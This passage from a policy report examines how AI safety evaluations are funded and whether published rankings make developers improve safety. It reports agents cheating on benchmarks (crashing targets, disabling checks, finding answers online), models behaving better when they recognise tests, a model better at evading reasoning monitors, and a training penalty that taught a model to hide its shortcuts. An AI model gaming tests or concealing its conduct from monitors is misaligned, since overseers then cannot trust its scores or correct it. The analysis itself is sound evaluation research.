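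The same study gives some support to expensive tests, because benchmarks written by experts seemed to hold up better than others of a similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, but this is partly a result of the study's formula, which gives larger tests a smaller margin of error and so counts the same gap between scores as clearer. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test items private doesn't prevent saturation. Their sample had only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence against secrecy, and the purpose of secrecy is to protect a test from contamination.

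For safeguards, saturation may be the goal. If every model on the market refused to help with nerve gas under every attack in a sound test, the public would be safer, even though the test could no longer rank the models. The funder would then keep running a short version to catch any model whose safeguards weakened, and spend the rest of the money on harder attacks.

Relying on one test has other dangers. A developer that knows which test a regulator uses can prepare for that test and neglect closely related problems, as some carmakers neglected the passenger's side. A bug or a leak can also invalidate the only official score just when the regulator needs it. And if the test measures the wrong thing, nobody has a second result that might raise suspicions. Developers who report only BBQ accuracy as evidence about bias have this problem. Adding a second test by a different team, with a different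 format and judge, reduces these dangers far more than doubling the size of the first.

Concentrating funding also means relying heavily on one funder's judgement. The TELOS working group would have three months to identify its five problems. IFP wants outsiders to be able to propose ideas, which should help, but an office with five places will still reject almost all proposals. An office may also leave out a risk because it falls outside the office's mandate or because the government of the day doesn't want to hear about it. The EU's separate lots keep several risks from being neglected in this way, though officials still chose which risks to include. Smaller grants from several funders would make it easier for an unpopular idea to get a trial, provided the funders don't all consult the same few experts.

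### Which approach suits which purpose

A few expensive evaluations are better when a score will decide something important, such as whether a regulator blocks a model or a government department buys it. The developer's lawyers will look for any weakness in such a test, so the agency needs enough private test items to support a close decision, people to check the automated marking, and a second laboratory to repeat the result. Uplift studies should also be few and well funded, because researchers have to recruit participants and supervise them for long enough to see whether the model helped. Ten uplift studies that each have too few participants could all miss a real effect.

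Many cheap evaluations are better for finding out what could go wrong, and for studying subjects such as deception, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. These tests don't need to rank models. A small project that shows convincingly how an agent hides a mistake from its user has succeeded, even if the test is out of date a year later. The funder should choose projects that differ in method as well as topic, and should expect most of them to produce nothing useful.

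The cheapest sound way to monitor models regularly is to use a shortened form of an expensive test. A developer or agency can run it on every new version of a model and run the full test when the result changes sharply.

An office with TELOS's $25 million for evaluations could combine these approaches. It could start with 40 pilots at $100,000 each and then expand the best three at $5 million each, leaving $6 million to investigate surprises and replace worn-out test items. To qualify for expansion, a pilot would have to add something that existing tests miss, measure more than general capability, and give similar results when another team ran it. The office would end up with three large evaluations instead of five, but it would have evidence for each before spending most of the money. This plan is better for most AI risks because so few safety tests have been validated. But when officials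 already understand a danger well and misjudging it would be disastrous, as with help growing a pandemic virus, the office should fund a full evaluation at once and pay a separate team to build a second.

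## Do published rankings make developers improve safety?

Even a well-funded test improves safety only if developers respond to the results by making their models safer. People who publish rankings hope to give developers a reason to do this. There is evidence that developers pay attention to rankings, but most of it is about capability rankings. Developers can also often raise a score without making their models any safer.

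### How a ranking could influence a developer

Published rankings most obviously influence developers through customers. In *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, which relays a Bloomberg report about Google's Gemini 4, the Chinese journalist 鲍 explains that customers often judge models mainly by benchmark scores, which leads laboratories to work on the scores. Two people familiar with Gemini 4 told Bloomberg that it seemed to have this problem, doing well on benchmarks but disappointing some Google staff in real programming. Google called the claims about its performance inaccurate.

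Some developers also expect safety to attract customers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". To support this, OpenAI describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI drew on a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face to design the test, so that incident probably had more to do with the improvement than any ranking. GPT-6 Astra looked less safe in UK AISI's simulations, so OpenAI's figure alone would have given customers too much confidence.

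Government buyers could have a stronger influence because they can refuse to buy a model that does badly. However, there is no public example of a safety score deciding a contract. The evidence on investors is also limited. 鲍 reports that a rise in Alphabet's share price shrank after the doubts about Gemini 4 became public, but share prices move for many reasons, and those doubts were about programming rather than safety.

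Criticism can also motivate staff. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's chance of having the best model again had fallen to zero. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher later thanked SemiAnalysis for the motivation and said that one team had printed the article and kept it on their desks as a daily reminder. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model less than two months after the article, so much of the work must have started earlier. But the story shows that outside criticism can reach the people who build models. Whether a poor safety grade would have the same effect depends on how much they care about safety.

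Regulators can require all companies to follow a practice that some have adopted voluntarily. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay about Anthropic's safety framework, describes a hope that governments would treat such policies as a "floor" for regulation. The state laws on safety frameworks have partly done this, but they built on what companies were already doing, and there is no sign that a ranking led to them. Federal testing by NIST's center is still voluntary, so a bad result carries no automatic penalty.

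The best evidence about reputation comes from the company scorecards, but the changes that followed them were mostly in what companies disclose.

The clearest case of an outside test changing a model's safeguards involved no ranking. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It tested one early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off and found that the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused all along, so the change strengthened a second layer of protection. OpenAI may also have trained the model on requests very similar to those in the test. But the change came within about two weeks of a specific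 finding, so it is much easier to attribute to the tester than a change in a company's grade between yearly scorecards.

### Does competition favour alignment?

Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company that combines safety with commercial success puts pressure on its rivals to be safe too. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that something like this is happening, because companies that want to release better models quickly have a strong incentive to build tools that find and correct bad behaviour.

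The main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that holds long, realistic conversations with a model to try to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A second model scores the results. Over 2025, scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning one that the company can improve step by step.

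Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people often can't know in advance which measures will make them safer. They have to try things, find the faults and correct them, and each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, a company that stops developing models loses the knowledge it would need to make them safe. Rinehart acknowledges that the improvement may not continue with much more capable models.

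The falling scores are good news if they reflect how the models behave in ordinary use, but they don't show that competition was the cause. xAI competes in the same market but did not make the same progress. The conditions Leike described also make gaming likely, because a developer working on one score may improve it more than the behaviour it is meant to measure. Leike acknowledged that the metric was imperfect.

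Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, objected in April 2025 that competition doesn't ensure that every company is safe enough, though it can put pressure on companies to be safer, especially when customers complain. Anthropic often cites its safety framework, published in September 2023, as an example of the race to the top, but Meta didn't publish one until 17 months later.

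Even then, competition may not have been the reason. Meta published its framework shortly before a deadline that companies had accepted at the Seoul summit. The framework was also weak in places. Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* points out that a model would cross one of Meta's risk thresholds only if it had all the abilities needed to carry out the threat, so a model that helped with just one important step would not count. Meta has since updated its framework and announced regular reports on how it meets its own standards. This fits Rinehart's argument, but by then new laws were also pushing companies toward such measures.

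Rinehart and Adler can both be right, since developers can improve on average while one falls far behind. How much that one developer matters depends on the danger. A bank that avoids xAI's models is largely protected from their faults, but someone planning an attack can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so good safeguards on other models don't protect the public.

Competition also gives companies a reason to fix the faults their customers notice. A customer will notice when a model lies about its work, but is unlikely to notice that the same model would help a stranger make a nerve agent. Competition may even discourage spending on preventing that kind of misuse. *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough*, by the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, cites a later article in which Adler said competitive pressure was leading companies to sacrifice safety.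 A public ranking could help by making hidden faults visible, provided customers care about harm to other people.

### What a developer buys when it is paid by the point

In a simple model, whether a ranking leads to real improvement depends on how much a higher score earns a developer and how much each way of raising it costs. Suppose a developer can raise its safety score by one point for $1 million through real safety work, such as better training and filters. Tuning the model to the test, for example by training it to refuse requests that look like the test items, gains a point for $200,000. If each point brings in $500,000 in extra sales, tuning earns $300,000 a point and real work loses $500,000. If each point brings in $1.5 million, both are profitable, but the developer will start with tuning because it earns more.

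Held-out data makes tuning less effective. Let s be the share of the tuned gain that carries over to items the developer has never seen. The price of a tuned point on the secret test is then

price = $200,000 / s.

| Share of the gain that carries over | Price of a tuned point | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 | Tuning |
| 50% | $400,000 | Tuning |
| 20% | $1 million | Equal |
| 10% | $2 million | Real safety work |

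In this example, secrecy changes the developer's choice only if it removes more than four fifths of the tuned gain. It may remove less than that if the secret items closely resemble a public practice set. Secrecy also can't give the developer a reason to improve. With s at 10% and a point still worth $500,000, the developer would choose neither tuning nor real work. Tuning wouldn't inflate the ranking, but the ranking wouldn't improve safety unless a point were worth at least $1 million.

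Changing the test works in a similar way. Suppose tuned gains disappear whenever the publisher replaces the test, while real gains last. With a new test every year, a developer would have to tune three times over three years, costing $600,000 a point, still less than the $1 million for real improvement. With a new test every six months, tuning would cost $1.2 million a point, more than real improvement. In practice, real gains also fade as attackers find new methods, so the publisher might have to change the test even more often.

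A minimum standard affects which companies improve. Suppose secrecy works well enough that only real safety work raises a company's score, and each point costs $1 million. Suppose also that moving up one place in a ranking brings in $5 million, while scoring below a minimum of 70 loses a company $25 million in contracts.

| Company | Score | Cost of moving up one place | Response to the ranking | Response to the minimum |
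|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | Already first | None | None |
| Q | 80 | $16 million | None, unless R overtakes it | None |
| R | 78 | $3 million | Overtakes Q | None |
| S | 50 | $29 million | None | Gains 20 points for $20 million |

The ranking makes Q and R compete, because their scores are close, but gives S no reason to act. A minimum standard has the opposite effect, giving S a reason to improve but not Q or R. The minimum does more good for safeguards against misuse, because an attacker would choose S. But a company with a score of 40 would have to spend $30 million to keep $25 million in contracts, so it would accept the loss. To get the worst companies to improve, a government would have to make failure more expensive or ban their models. A minimum standard also needs secret test items, because otherwise S could reach 70 by tuning its model to the test for only $4 million.

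Unlike in this model, the first few points usually take less effort to gain than the last few, and some developers would do safety work without being paid for it. But for any developer that cares about its rank, it matters how much effort tuning takes compared with improving safety, and several findings suggest that tuning can take little.

### Many private entries, one public score

The best-documented case of developers choosing which scores to show comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by how much people like their answers. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes.

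*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10 versions in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

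Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. The expected gain is

gain = z × σ,

where σ is the standard error of one score and z depends on the number of versions. It is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so σ was about 11. A developer who entered 27 identical copies could expect to gain about 21 points from luck alone. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

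How much the practice distorted the main ranking is in dispute. In one place the study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena, as the site's operator is now called, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. The formula supports Arena's estimate of the gain. A gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with that many votes. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a spread of about 65, far more than luck would produce, so most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the versions.

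Arena thinks it is good if private testing helps a developer find its best version. That is reasonable when the public gets the version that earned the score, but the programmer Simon Willison recalls that Meta released a different Llama 4 model from the one that topped the leaderboard. Both sides also have something at stake. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on its reputation for fair rankings.

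Arena said that it would mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, and would remove the label after collecting 2,000 new votes on the released model. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many private versions a developer could test, for example to three at a time. The same problem could arise with safety leaderboards if a developer paid for private tests of several versions and released the one that did best. A publisher could guard against this by running new tests on the version customers use.

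The study also shows how effective tuning can be. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed items and a language model as judge, whereas Arena uses live votes from people. That is a fair objection to applying the result to Arena, but many safety benchmarks also have fixed items and an automated judge, so the experiment may be a better guide to them.

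### Agents that cheat and models that recognise tests

A developer can also benefit from gaming that it never planned. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search CAISI's records of past evaluations for agents that had passed a task in an unintended way. On CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, at least 4.8% of attempts succeeded through cheating. The agents crashed the target server with a flood of requests or a similar attack instead of using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. On Cybench, at least 0.3% succeeded by finding answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, agents looked up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of attempts and disabled the checks in at least 0.2%.

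Most of these rates are too low to change a ranking much, but 4.8 points could easily reorder models with similar scores. CAISI's *Background* to the findings describes larger effects elsewhere. Models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to a site that hosted many benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* describes how a team at Berkeley got almost perfect scores on eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

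A developer that rewards its models for passing tests during training may unintentionally teach them to cheat. In the incentive model, raising a score by tuning to the test then takes almost no effort. CAISI also points out that cheating makes comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions gets a lower score than one that doesn't. On a test of dangerous abilities, cheating can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

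Evaluators can prevent much of this cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the center now runs its programming tests offline and limits hacking tests to approved websites. It has also rewritten its instructions to specify what counts as cheating, and it uses several language models to review the test records. CAISI suggests adding checks that the agent can't see, and asks evaluators to share records so that outsiders can look for cheating. These precautions take staff time, which is another reason to run fewer, better tests when a ranking depends on them.

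A model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it is harder to deal with. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that, according to the card, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models got similar scores on most alignment tests.

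Models that recognise tests could distort a ranking. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it treats as real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, its measured rate is 5.5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The successor would rank higher without being any safer in ordinary use.

OpenAI's finding doesn't prove that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, because a model can recognise a test and behave the same anyway. But similar scores from a model that recognises more tests are less reassuring than they look, and Mowshowitz takes them as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. Keeping test items secret doesn't solve this problem, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before.

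### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Google has published an example of a measure improving while the behaviour did not. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally included a penalty, applied to the model's written reasoning, for taking shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them. The run was small, and none of Google's released models came from it.

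During training, the model used terms related to cheating 61% less often, but features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only its reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

If the 26% increase reflects the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less often.

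The same thing could happen with a public ranking that scored models on what they write in their reasoning. Developers would have an incentive to train the evidence out of that reasoning, and monitors would then miss more of the behaviour they look for. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Publishers of rankings can reduce the risk by scoring what a model did, such as whether it deleted a file, and using the written reasoning only to help explain it.

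### What changed after publication

| What people ranked or graded | What changed afterwards | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition programs (NIST) | The best program's misses fell about 18-fold in five years | Neural networks spread through the industry |
| AI companies' safety practices (AI Safety Index) | More companies answered the survey and Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, but four companies weakened their pledges to pause | New laws for the first two, and competition for the pledges |
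| AI developers' disclosures (Foundation Model Transparency Index) | Developers disclosed 16.6 new items each on average in 2024, but some disclosed much less in 2025 | Developers could choose not to take part, and the questions changed in 2025 |
| Attempts to persuade people of harmful views (FAR.AI) | New OpenAI and Anthropic models almost stopped, while Google's did worse on one setting | OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates were already falling |
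| Safeguards of GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | The next version was still easy to break | Z.ai had only four weeks to respond |
| Misaligned behaviour (Petri) | Scores improved at three companies in 2025, but not at xAI | Better training methods, tuning to the test, or models that recognise it |
| Crash protection on the driver's side (IIHS) | Makers redesigned 97 vehicles, and some left the passenger's side weaker | Very little, since cheaper materials or new rules would not favour one side |
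| Heart surgeons' death rates (New York and Pennsylvania) | Surgeons operated on healthier patients, and some sicker patients did worse | Other changes in the two states' hospitals |
| Restaurant hygiene (Los Angeles) | Scores rose and food-related illness fell | Lenient inspectors, and the end of a salmonella outbreak |

The crash tests are the strongest evidence that ratings can make products safer, while the strongest evidence that ratings can cause harm comes from the surgeons' report cards. Carmakers and surgeons both adapted their behavior closely to how they were rated.

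For AI, the best-supported claim is that developers disclose more when someone asks them specific questions and publishes the answers. They did so in the 2024 transparency reports, but the effect did not always last.

There is no good evidence yet that a published ranking has made AI models safer. FAR.AI's persuasion test comes closest, because it covers the same companies before and after publication. But the companies all had the same publicity, and their results moved in different directions. The Petri scores aren't good evidence either, because at least one developer uses the tool that produces them to improve its models. The newest safeguard leaderboards might have an effect, but they are too recent to show one.

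The claim that public grades make companies keep their promises has the least support, because companies retreated from their pledges to pause while the AI Safety Index was grading them.
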